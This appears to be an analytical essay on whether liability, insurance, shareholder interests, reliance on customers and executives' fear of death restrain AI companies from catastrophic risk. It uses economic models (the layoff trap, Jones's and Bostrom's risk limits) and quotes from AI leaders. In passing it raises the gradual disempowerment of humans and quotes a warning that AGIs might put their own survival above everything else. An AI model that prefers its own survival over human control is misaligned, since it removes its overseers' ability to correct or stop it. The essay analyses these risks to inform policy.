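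Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability has limited ability to govern the risks of frontier AI and should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers put risks on other people. Regulators do have an advantage for very large disasters because they can require the $5 billion safeguard beforehand, whatever the company is worth. Shavell makes the same case for regulation, but adds that regulation works only as well as the regulator's rules and does not make companies pay for the risk that remains.

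Another argument is that full liability would make AI companies too cautious. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, raises the worry that they collect only part of the value they create. A company that bears all the harm from a project but collects a tenth of its benefits will reject the project unless the benefits are at least ten times the expected harm. This is the counterpart to Barnett's argument, and it is a good reason to consider benefits as well as harm. One reply, which Nottingham also gives, is to make the company pay for the harm and subsidise the benefits separately. The size of that subsidy would be visible, whereas exempting a company from liability subsidises risk by an unstated amount.

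### Insurance, and what insurers leave out

A company that can't pay for a disaster also has little reason to insure against it, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends 70% of the premium on such losses. For a company with $1 trillion facing a $20 trillion loss, the share would be 95%.

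Insurers are also reluctant to cover AI catastrophes. Trout reports that AI companies' existing insurance probably covers most of the small accidents so far, such as chatbots inventing facts. But it almost certainly excludes catastrophes involving war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or failures of critical infrastructure, and it limits the payout for any single claim. More insurers have begun to exclude AI losses altogether, and by late 2025 Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Specialist start-ups and a few large insurers sell AI cover, but only for small and medium accidents.

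Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, in a passage that CBS News quotes, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The $20 trillion disaster would cost a thousand times Trout's limit of $20 billion for one company. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, and they also need it for hurricanes and all their other claims.

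A government could make insurance compulsory. In Shavell's model, this works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. With full cover, the insurer would charge a company $20 billion less if it bought the safeguard, so the company would buy it. If the insurer can't see the difference, compulsory insurance makes things worse, because the company pays the same premium whatever it does and the insurer pays for any accident. A purely selfish company would then take no care at all. An insurer can check that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device much more easily than it can check how well the plant trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer could probably confirm that an AI company ran a test, but not how hard the staff looked for a bad result.

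A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that requiring either minimum assets or insurance can keep out companies that ought to operate but have too few assets. A minimum also wouldn't ensure that a company could pay for the largest disasters, since no AI company has $20 trillion.

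Trout argues that compulsory insurance could still reduce the danger, but only if the government designs it carefully. A broad requirement with limits of around $100 million would do little. Insurers would sell many small policies and wait to learn from the claims. They would exclude the worst cases if the law let them. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover and so have little reason to challenge them.

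The better version would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and to a short list of catastrophic risks. It would require a minimum of about $2 billion of cover and forbid captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Insurers would need strong credit ratings and could not exclude the catastrophes that policies usually exclude. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million of cover, so the government would encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the AI companies did not form one, the government would threaten to force the insurance industry to provide joint cover.

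A mutual insurer would have a reason to pay for safety research that helps all its members, and to stop any one of them from causing claims that the others would have to help pay. Strict liability also matters, because under negligence an insurer can cut its costs by helping a client look careful or hide damaging information. Researchers have found insurers doing this in cyber insurance. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance reduced catastrophic pollution such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes increased pollution from small, frequent incidents. Trout also cites a 2019 study of drilling by Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve safety where companies would otherwise be judgment-proof.

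Even the better version would not give the company enough reason to buy the $5 billion safeguard. An insurer that covers $2 billion saves $2 million on average when the chance of a claim falls by 0.1 percentage points. It would have no financial reason to offer a larger discount than that, or to insist on a precaution that costs the client 2,500 times as much. Trout has a more modest expectation, that insurance will set a minimum standard of safety. An insurer could insist on cheap precautions that a hurried company had overlooked, and it would employ people to think about disasters full-time.

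Trout hopes that preventing disasters small enough to insure will help prevent those that are too big. Weil makes the same assumption about near misses, and it is more plausible for some dangers than for others. For example, better control of what AI agents can do on a company's network might prevent both a costly break-in and something much worse. Insurers are also poor at foreseeing new kinds of disaster. Trout points out that they failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long COVID-19 lockdowns, although governments and markets did no better.

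### Slow harms and harms with many causes

In practice, victims may never be able to show who harmed them. The discussion so far has ignored this by assuming that the company always has to pay as much as it can. If victims can prove the company's responsibility in only one case out of ten, its expected bill falls to a tenth, even for harms it could easily afford. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because it would be so hard to show which agent caused which harm.

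Delay has a similar effect. People who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s became ill and sued decades later. By then some of the companies responsible had ceased to exist, and insurers could no longer change anyone's behaviour by raising premiums. Even a company that expects to survive will care less about a payment that is decades away. If it discounts future money at 8% a year, a payment of $1 billion in thirty years is equivalent to about $100 million today. Its managers may discount the payment much more heavily, since most of them will have left by then.

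These problems affect harms of every size. A company could do modest damage to each of several million people, such as by slowly making them worse at their jobs or more dependent on a chatbot, and have plenty of money to compensate them but never have to.

### Owners who also own everything else

The calculation so far treats the company's owners as if they had no other investments. Many shareholders also own small stakes in many other companies, through a pension or an index fund. A disaster would hurt those investments too, so these shareholders would bear more of the harm than the company would.

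Suppose the $20 trillion disaster wipes out $10 trillion of share value, including the AI company's own $1 trillion. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company would lose $100 billion. The safeguard would cost the fund $50 million and save it 0.1% of that loss, or $100 million, so the fund would want the company to buy it. An investor who owned 1% of the AI company and nothing else would also pay $50 million but save only $10 million.

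This is a serious argument that developers' interests lie close to society's, because the fund loses the money whether or not anyone can prove in court that the company caused the disaster. But the fund still ignores half of the harm in this example, including deaths, lost wages and damage to people who own no shares. If the disaster destroyed less than $5 trillion of share values, the fund would reject the safeguard, as the AI company would. The fund also has to know that the safeguard exists, and companies rarely ask shareholders to vote on how much testing a model needs.

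At Anthropic, a vote by the other shareholders would not be enough, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Founders also tend to have most of their wealth in their own company, so their financial interest is closer to that of an investor who owns nothing else.

The same votes would let Anthropic's founders spend the $5 billion even if most other shareholders objected. On these figures, the founders would lose money by spending it, so they would need a non-financial reason.

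## Whether AI companies will go on needing human customers

Courts would do little to make an AI company pay for mass unemployment, because employers are generally free to replace staff with software. But mass unemployment could still reduce the company's sales, because people who lose their wages buy less, and the businesses that sold to them then spend less, including on AI.

In 2026, Citrini Research described an imaginary 2028 in which powerful models make much of the workforce redundant. The prospect that consumer spending might collapse frightened investors more than the automation itself, according to the Bulgarian news report *Ако AI съкрати офисните работници, това ще е лоша новина* from Dir.bg. Alap Shah, who co-wrote the scenario, warned that layoffs of even 5% over a few years could set off a chain reaction. But seeing the danger may not be enough to prevent it, because a company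 that lays someone off loses only a small part of that person's spending.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of *N* identical firms that compete with one another. Each firm decides how many of its jobs to give to AI. A worker costs *w* a year and an AI system that does the same job costs *c*, so automating the job saves

*s* = *w* − *c*

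The worker who loses the job recovers a fraction *η* of the lost pay, through new work or government payments. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

The firms share this loss equally, so a firm automates if its saving *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, its share of the lost sales. But the firms as a group gain only if *s* is greater than the full loss *ℓ*.

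Suppose ten firms each have one job they could automate. Each worker earns $50,000 and an AI system to do the job costs $40,000, so a firm that automates its job saves $10,000. The worker it replaces recovers 40% of the lost pay and has $30,000 less to spend, half of which would have gone to these ten firms. Together they lose $15,000 in sales, or $1,500 each, so the firm that automated the job comes out $8,500 ahead.

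When all ten firms do the same, each saves $10,000 but loses $15,000, so it ends up $5,000 worse off. Every firm can foresee this but still goes ahead, because a firm that held back alone would save nothing and lose $13,500 from the other nine layoffs.

An agreement would be hard to keep for the same reason. Seven firms under one contract would want to avoid layoffs, since together they would bear $10,500 of the loss from each one. But any of them could gain $8,500 by secretly breaking the contract, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that rivals cannot easily check how many jobs a firm has automated. A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the whole $15,000 loss, so in this model more competition leads to more layoffs.

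The example depends on AI being fairly expensive. If it cost $10,000 instead of $40,000, each firm would save $40,000 and still lose only $15,000 in sales, so all ten would be better off after the layoffs and only the workers would be worse off. In the fuller version of the model, firms can automate too much for their own good even when AI is cheaper, because each further job is harder to automate than the last and firms continue past the point where automation raises their combined profits. If AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay, and half of income is spent within the industry, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profits.

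Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals. In the example, the tax is $13,500, which is more than the firm saves by automating the job. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would leave the number of layoffs unchanged because it would raise a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automated. A tax on profits would not help either. It takes the same percentage in both cases, so the more profitable choice stays more profitable.

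The model leaves out the company that sells the AI. In the example, that company collects $40,000 a year for each job, or $400,000 for all ten, while the ten firms' sales fall by $150,000. It has a strong reason to encourage all ten layoffs, at least until its customers become too poor to renew. A developer that sold to the whole economy would lose more in a general slump than any of the ten firms would, but it would share that loss with every other developer and keep its own fees.

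### Whether spending would fall

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a trap that firms could fall into, and do not claim that they already have. If laid-off workers soon found better-paid jobs, *η* would be greater than one and each layoff would increase every firm's sales. Firms would then automate too little. After earlier waves of technology, better-paid jobs often did appear eventually, but the workers who had been laid off typically suffered large and lasting losses of income.

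People disagree about whether AI will create enough new work. Fortune (2026) reports the optimistic case made by the venture capital firm a16z and a reply from the economist Anton Korinek, who argues that if AGI succeeds "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". New kinds of work help displaced people only if employers would rather hire a person than use AI, and AGI, by definition, could do most of the new jobs too.

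Owners spend money too, not just workers. This doesn't help the ten firms in the example, because their owners are $5,000 poorer and will spend less. But the model leaves out what happens to the $40,000 that each firm pays for AI. That money becomes income for the developer, chip makers and power companies, whose staff and shareholders spend part of it. Rising share prices also increase spending. Goldman Sachs estimates that gains in AI-related shares added about 0.4 percentage points to the growth of American consumer spending over the past year, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Shareholders could cut this extra spending just as quickly if prices fell.

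Governments and central banks can also keep people spending. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which automation moves income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to wealthy owners, who save much more. If policymakers do not respond, sales fall, firms invest less, and output drops even though the technology has improved. If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, firms invest heavily in the new machines and output booms. Workers get a smaller share of the larger output, but in time they consume more than before.

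In the model, the central bank's policy has limits. It raises inflation at first, and later the bank may be unable to cut interest rates far enough because they are already at zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. They do not predict a slump, but think policy may determine whether AI brings a slump or a boom.

A government that could prevent a slump may still fail to do so. In a November 2026 discussion covered in IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, Paul Krugman predicted that if AI investment crashed within two years, the government would not change taxes or spending in response, because the White House and Congress would be unable to agree. Jason Furman was less sure, since President Trump had acted aggressively during the COVID-19 pandemic.

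Some economists think rapid growth and mass unemployment cannot happen at the same time. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, describes an extreme scenario that Anthropic published before its share sale. In that scenario, by 2030 nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job, workers' share of national income has fallen from 60% to 45%, and the economy is growing by 15% a year. The Dutch economist Servaas Storm asks where the growth in demand would come from with so many people unemployed.

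If workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, their total pay still rises as long as the economy grows by more than a third. At 15% growth a year, that would take little more than two years. Workers as a group could then have more to spend, even if many of them earned nothing. Storm's other objection is stronger. He calculates that the scenario needs productivity to rise by more than 9% a year, which he says has never happened. Without any growth, the same fall in workers' share would cut their total pay by a quarter.

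### Jobs in 2026

So far AI has not caused anything like a collapse in spending. American unemployment was about 4.1% in September 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 120,136 job cuts that employers announced from January to September and blamed on AI, about 21% of all announced cuts, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026).

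Announcements like these are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because companies look better blaming layoffs on AI than on poor sales. Greg Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told CBS News (*AI job cuts are rising*, 2026) that he was not entirely sure AI was replacing the workers who had been laid off. Companies were trying to cut their wage bills while spending heavily on AI.

The effect is clearer in hiring. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported in Realtid's *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026), 4% of service companies had laid off staff because of AI in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier, and about 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Young people are the most affected. Stanford researchers found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22 to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, and their August 2026 update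 put the gap at 19%.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI slows American job growth by about 25,000 jobs a month where it replaces workers and adds 9,000 where it helps them. According to CBS News, the net reduction of 16,000 a month raised unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points in a year. Data centre construction has offset some of the weakness in office work, but those construction jobs could disappear if building slows.

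These losses are too small to test whether mass unemployment would hurt AI companies. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Harvard Gazette that the effects so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. He expects significant job losses over the coming decades but thinks most of those affected will find new work. In one scenario he modelled with two colleagues, AI keeps about 3 million Americans, or 2% of the labour force, out of work at any given time.

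Harm on that scale would be terrible for millions of people but would leave AI companies with nearly all of their market. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2–4% over five years, which would also leave that market nearly intact. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to prevent job losses only if the losses were much larger.

A recession could cause larger job losses. Companies often automate more when sales are weak, and Furman fears that they would use a recession to lay people off and then not hire them back.

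### Who pays for AI

Developers differ in how directly they depend on ordinary people's wages. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that businesses supply more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue. The research firm Emarketer expects only 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. If households cancelled their subscriptions, it would therefore hurt OpenAI sooner than Anthropic.

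Most of Anthropic's business customers still need human customers of their own. But a company that replaces workers with AI pays for it with money it used to spend on wages, so the developer's income can grow while workers' income shrinks. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* explains that Anthropic, in its prospectus, measures its opportunity by the work of the world's knowledge workers, which it values at more than $40 trillion a year. This is not a sales forecast, and Anthropic says its near-term opportunity is to make these people more productive. But if AI could do the work without them, Anthropic could sell that work to their employers.

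Suppose 80% of a developer's sales ultimately depend on what ordinary households buy. If a slump halved household spending, the developer would lose roughly 40% of its sales. If the share that depends on households later fell to 20%, the same slump would reduce its sales by only about 10%. Its interest in households' prosperity would then be a quarter of what it was, even if it were selling more than ever.

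Ordinary households' share of demand could fall because companies, governments and wealthy owners can buy a great deal that those households never will, and production can serve these buyers' purposes rather than most people's. A developer might sell AI to a robot maker, which sells robots to mines and chip factories, which supply the developer's next data centre. Governments might buy weapons and surveillance. AI systems with their own budgets could also add to demand, much as a growing human population does.

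### Oil states and the intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that relies on income tax does better when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, whereas a government that sells oil can grow rich without paying for either. Ordinary citizens often fare worse in such oil-funded countries than in countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

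Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces labour to affect companies and governments in the same way. Those that earn their money from AI would no longer depend on people for revenue, and would get little back from investing in them. A company could behave this way without disliking anyone, because it would no longer lose money when people did badly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from income to control. People influence companies and governments partly because both need their work. As AI takes over more of that work, people could gradually and permanently lose this influence. Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives could cause an existential catastrophe in this way, without any sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system. Preventing it would take international coordination, regulation and much new research.

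The possibility that AI companies will stop needing human customers is a more serious problem than the layoff trap for the claim that self-interest restrains them. Firms in the trap are hurt by their own layoffs, so a tax or an enforceable agreement could raise their profits. A developer that no longer needed human customers would have no commercial reason to want either.

The comparison with oil is open to dispute. Paul Krugman calls the resource curse a "familiar though controversial proposition". Most published studies of its political side find a curse, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only in certain periods and places. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The United States and many other countries where people build or buy frontier AI also have elections, courts and an educated population. AI might still be worse than oil in one respect,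 because an oil state needs people to run its army and tax offices, and sufficiently capable AI could replace them too.

The August 2026 paper *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', and points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is questionable because AI companies need investors, electricity, building permits and chips from several countries, and people who are losing their jobs can still vote. They could interrupt the process long before they became powerless. Public hostility to data centres is already an obstacle, and Dario Amodei thinks much of it reflects a wider anxiety about AI's effect on the economy.

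But people would have to react while governments and companies still needed them. A slow loss of influence makes this harder, since each year's change may look tolerable.

### Anthropic's proposals for displaced workers

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that the market may not solve the problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" but thinks there is a decent chance that AI will cause it. He says Anthropic works with its customers to find new ways for their existing staff to bring in revenue, so that they do not use AI only to cut costs. But he does not rely on this, and most of his proposals are for governments.

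He wants them to track job losses better and to pay for training and for matching workers with employers. He also suggests wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he thinks a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. Another possibility is universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments of their own.

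In the layoff model, wage insurance raises *η*, so each layoff removes less spending. A tax credit for keeping a worker directly affects the employer's decision. In the example, any credit above $8,500 would make the firm keep the job. A basic income would support laid-off workers and help businesses' sales, but firms would still lay off just as many people.

Anthropic has so far promised much less than these policies would cost. It says it will back its proposals on job displacement with substantial funding, and Hindustan Times reports that it has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects with governments. The $200 million is about 0.15% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September. Governments would pay for the expensive part, although Amodei includes AI companies among those they could tax.

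Capital accounts come closest to answering Drago and Laine's argument, because people would have an income even if no employer needed them. They would also remain customers, which would suit the AI companies. But a small account would not replace a salary, and someone would have to fund it. A government would find it easier to make AI companies contribute while it still depended on its citizens for taxes and work.

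## How company leaders weigh a danger they share

An AI company that no longer needed human customers would still have human leaders, who would die with everyone else if its systems caused extinction. They could not insure against that or shift the harm to someone else. But people who want to live still accept some risk of death, for example when they climb mountains or have surgery. How far the fear of death restrains a company depends on how much risk its leaders will take and what they hope to gain.

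### The most risk a person would accept

Suppose a woman who runs an AI company values her life as it is at 1, her life after AI succeeds at *G*, and death at 0. If going ahead kills her with probability *r*, it is worth (1 − *r*)*G* to her on average, while never going ahead is worth 1. She goes ahead if

*r* < 1 − 1/*G*

If *G* is 1.25, four years of the new life are worth as much to her as five years of the old one, and she accepts any risk below 20%. If *G* is 2, she accepts any risk below 50%. Even if *G* is only 1.05, she accepts a risk of almost 5%.

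People with more to gain accept more risk. A typical member of the public might expect better medicine and cheaper goods, which give them a *G* of 1.1 and a limit of 9%. The woman who runs the company might also expect fame, wealth and influence over what happens next, which raise her *G* to 1.25 and her limit to 20%. If the risk is 15%, she goes ahead with a project that the typical person would refuse but has no vote on.

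An executive and the public can still disagree about a project that might kill them both, because she gains more if it succeeds. This is a problem for Barnett's argument that the shared risk of death brings companies' incentives close to society's.

*G* also depends on how much someone cares about unborn people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. A selfish sixty-year-old has perhaps 25 years to lose, whereas humanity could lose every future generation.

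The formula assumes the executive must build now or never. If another year of testing would cut the risk from 15% to 10%, her average outcome would rise from 1.06 to 1.13, and she would probably wait. The formula explains why someone who wants to live might build dangerous AI at all, but not why she would hurry. She might hurry because a rival could build it first.

### Jones's estimates

Chad Jones, the economist whose model Barnett borrowed, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. His working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), starts with an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year it runs, though he admits he made up the 1%.

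Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year therefore costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings a gain of 10%. As people get richer, they value their lives more, and society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

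How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, which economists call logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a 33% chance of extinction over the whole period. Many economists think the benefit shrinks faster than that. They describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk of extinction a year, society shouldn't start it in either case.

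Jones also works out the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows because wellbeing has a ceiling there. With a coefficient of 2, the ceiling is only a sixth higher than an average American's wellbeing today, so *G* cannot exceed 7/6 and the limit on acceptable risk would be 14%. Jones's figure is half that because ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway. His model puts no such ceiling on the gain from a longer life. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100, even the more cautious societies in the table should accept a risk of more than 25%.

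These figures are for a whole society. Jones points out that individuals would disagree, and that rich people should be much less willing to gamble than poor people because they already live well. Applied to individuals, his first model implies that anyone who consumes more than 55 times the American average, about $2.2 million a year, should refuse the gamble even under logarithmic utility, and many AI executives could easily spend that much.

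So the prospect of spending more money doesn't explain well why a billionaire would risk death, unless he expects his spending to grow much faster than everyone else's. Power, a place in history or a much longer life would explain it better. Or company founders may mind risk less than most people do. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) wonders, next to the 33% figure, whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse".

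Jones's first paper leaves out the option of paying to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that in most of the cases he considers, even a selfish public that gives no weight to future generations would be justified in spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year.

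### Bostrom's 1,400-year lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets much higher limits because he thinks AI could do far more than halve the death rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die anyway.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If AI permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. That is 35 times as long (*G* = 35), so launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, *G* would be 1.5 and the limit would be 33%.

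The 97% figure is easy to misuse. It treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to next year, and it compares launching now with never launching. It also leaves out people not yet born, because Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of those alive today. He acknowledges that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. They might refuse even if winning added an extra year, although the simple model treats that as a good bet. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would cite the paper as vague support for going faster. Bostrom says in the paper that his models do not imply any particular policy on their own.

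The models that allow for waiting are more useful here. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. If research removes half of it each year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 1%, it is best to launch immediately unless research is extraordinarily fast. The best wait is longer for people who care less about the distant future, because they have less to gain from centuries of extra life. Discounting future years by 3% a year extends the eight-month wait to 2.6 years.

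Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In his models, the best course is therefore often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. This gives some support to the claim that self-interest restrains developers, because even someone who cared only about living for centuries would often want that pause, provided nobody else could launch first.

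Bostrom says old and sick people should be in more of a hurry for AI to be launched, because they may not survive a long wait. Poor and unhappy people have less to lose. By this reasoning, a healthy forty-year-old executive with a pleasant life ought to be unusually patient. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but leaves this out of the models.

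People don't always have the preferences that the models assign to them. The models imply that Haggstrom, at 58, should be keener than most people to hurry AI development. But in *Full speed ahead* he finds the case for accelerating it abhorrent in present circumstances, and he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### What leaders have said about the danger

A leader's own estimate of *r* matters at least as much as the limit. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements from people who build AI and think it might kill everyone. In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest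 threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

In October 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and added that this left a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. If the choice had been his alone, and the catastrophe would have killed him, going ahead at a 25% risk would have required a *G* of at least 1.33. But some people might survive such a catastrophe, and other people were also building AI.

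Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been slow to pursue AI and robots because he didn't want to "make Terminator real". He had since decided that they would be developed whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

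In his last remark, Musk gives some value to the disaster itself, which the formula assumes is worth 0. Larry Page, the Google co-founder, reportedly does too. He once argued with Musk that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best should win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. If the disaster is worth *D* instead of 0, the limit becomes (*G* − 1)/(*G* − *D*). For someone with a *G* of 1.25 who values the disaster at 0.5, the limit rises from 20% to 33%.

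Other leaders have dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical". In 2018, Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". That November, *The New Yorker* quoted Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, comparing AI to a microwave oven. A leader who sincerely believes the danger isn't real has no reason to hold back for fear of his own death.

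Most of these statements are from 2023 or earlier, when AI models were far weaker, and the speakers may have changed their minds. They also had reasons to adjust what they said to their listeners. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015, talk of the end of the world helped to attract money from funders who took the danger seriously. A large company has to reassure investors and regulators. By November 2023 Altman was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, although he may just have become more optimistic. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes testimony to Congress in which Amodei compared near-future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which can be lethal if badly designed. That comparison suggests a much smaller danger than a 10% chance that civilisation will end.

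Yudkowsky and Soares contrast these estimates with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. In the formula, that limit corresponds to a *G* of 1.00001. Most drivers surely value crossing a river more than that, but engineers are deciding for thousands of people who have not agreed to the risk. AI executives are also deciding for other people, and the formula covers only the risk they would accept for themselves.

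### How the least worried come to decide

Suppose a hundred people could run an AI company, and each would accept a risk of up to 20%. Half of them think the risk is 5% and half think it is 40%. Only those who think it is 5% will take the job. The average estimate among all hundred is 22.5%, which is above everyone's limit, but every company will be led by someone who thinks the risk is 5%. This can happen even if nobody changes their mind or is more selfish than anyone else.

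Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of selection happened when OpenAI was founded. They write that none of the people who already worried in 2015 that it might be very hard to make a superintelligence pursue the right goals founded the company. In their view, the founders had found a way to convince themselves that everything would be fine. The same selection happens later if worried employees resign and more relaxed people replace them.

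But the filter is far from perfect. Amodei's estimate suggests he was worried, and some worried people join AI companies because they hope to make the technology safer. Ilya Sutskever warned that the first AGIs might put their own survival above everything else if people did not program them correctly. His departure from OpenAI may have left it less cautious, but he stayed in the industry and founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

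The chance that some company launches a dangerous system also rises with the number of companies able to do so. Suppose a planned system has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and five companies could each launch it. Each would launch only if it believed the risk was under 20%, so all five would refuse if they knew the true risk. But the risk is hard to estimate, and each company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is under 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty companies, it is 88%.

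When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, whoever acts will tend to be the person who most overestimates the benefits or underestimates the danger, even if they all mean well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. One remedy is for each person to treat the others' restraint as evidence that he has made a mistake. For example, a company's managers could reasonably ask why four competent competitors with similar models had decided not to launch.

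The curse is weaker if the companies' mistakes are not independent. Developers read much of the same research and run similar tests, so they may all be right or all be wrong together. If they are all wrong, comparing decisions with other companies will do little to reveal the mistake.

In his 2025 exchange with Shulman, Barnett replied that the curse is a problem mainly when a project is harmful. If the project is good, it helps that any one company can go ahead without persuading the rest. He added that a veto creates the opposite problem. If five regulators could each block a good project and each had a one in ten chance of misjudging it, they would wrongly block it 41% of the time. This is a fair reply, but the two mistakes are not equally serious, because extinction is permanent and a regulator can later lift a mistaken ban.

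### Barnett on facts and values

Barnett attributes the apparent race to ordinary disagreement about facts and values, and his explanation also applies to the dispute between AI developers and their critics. On his account, the developers think extinction is less likely than their critics do, or they care more about the benefits.

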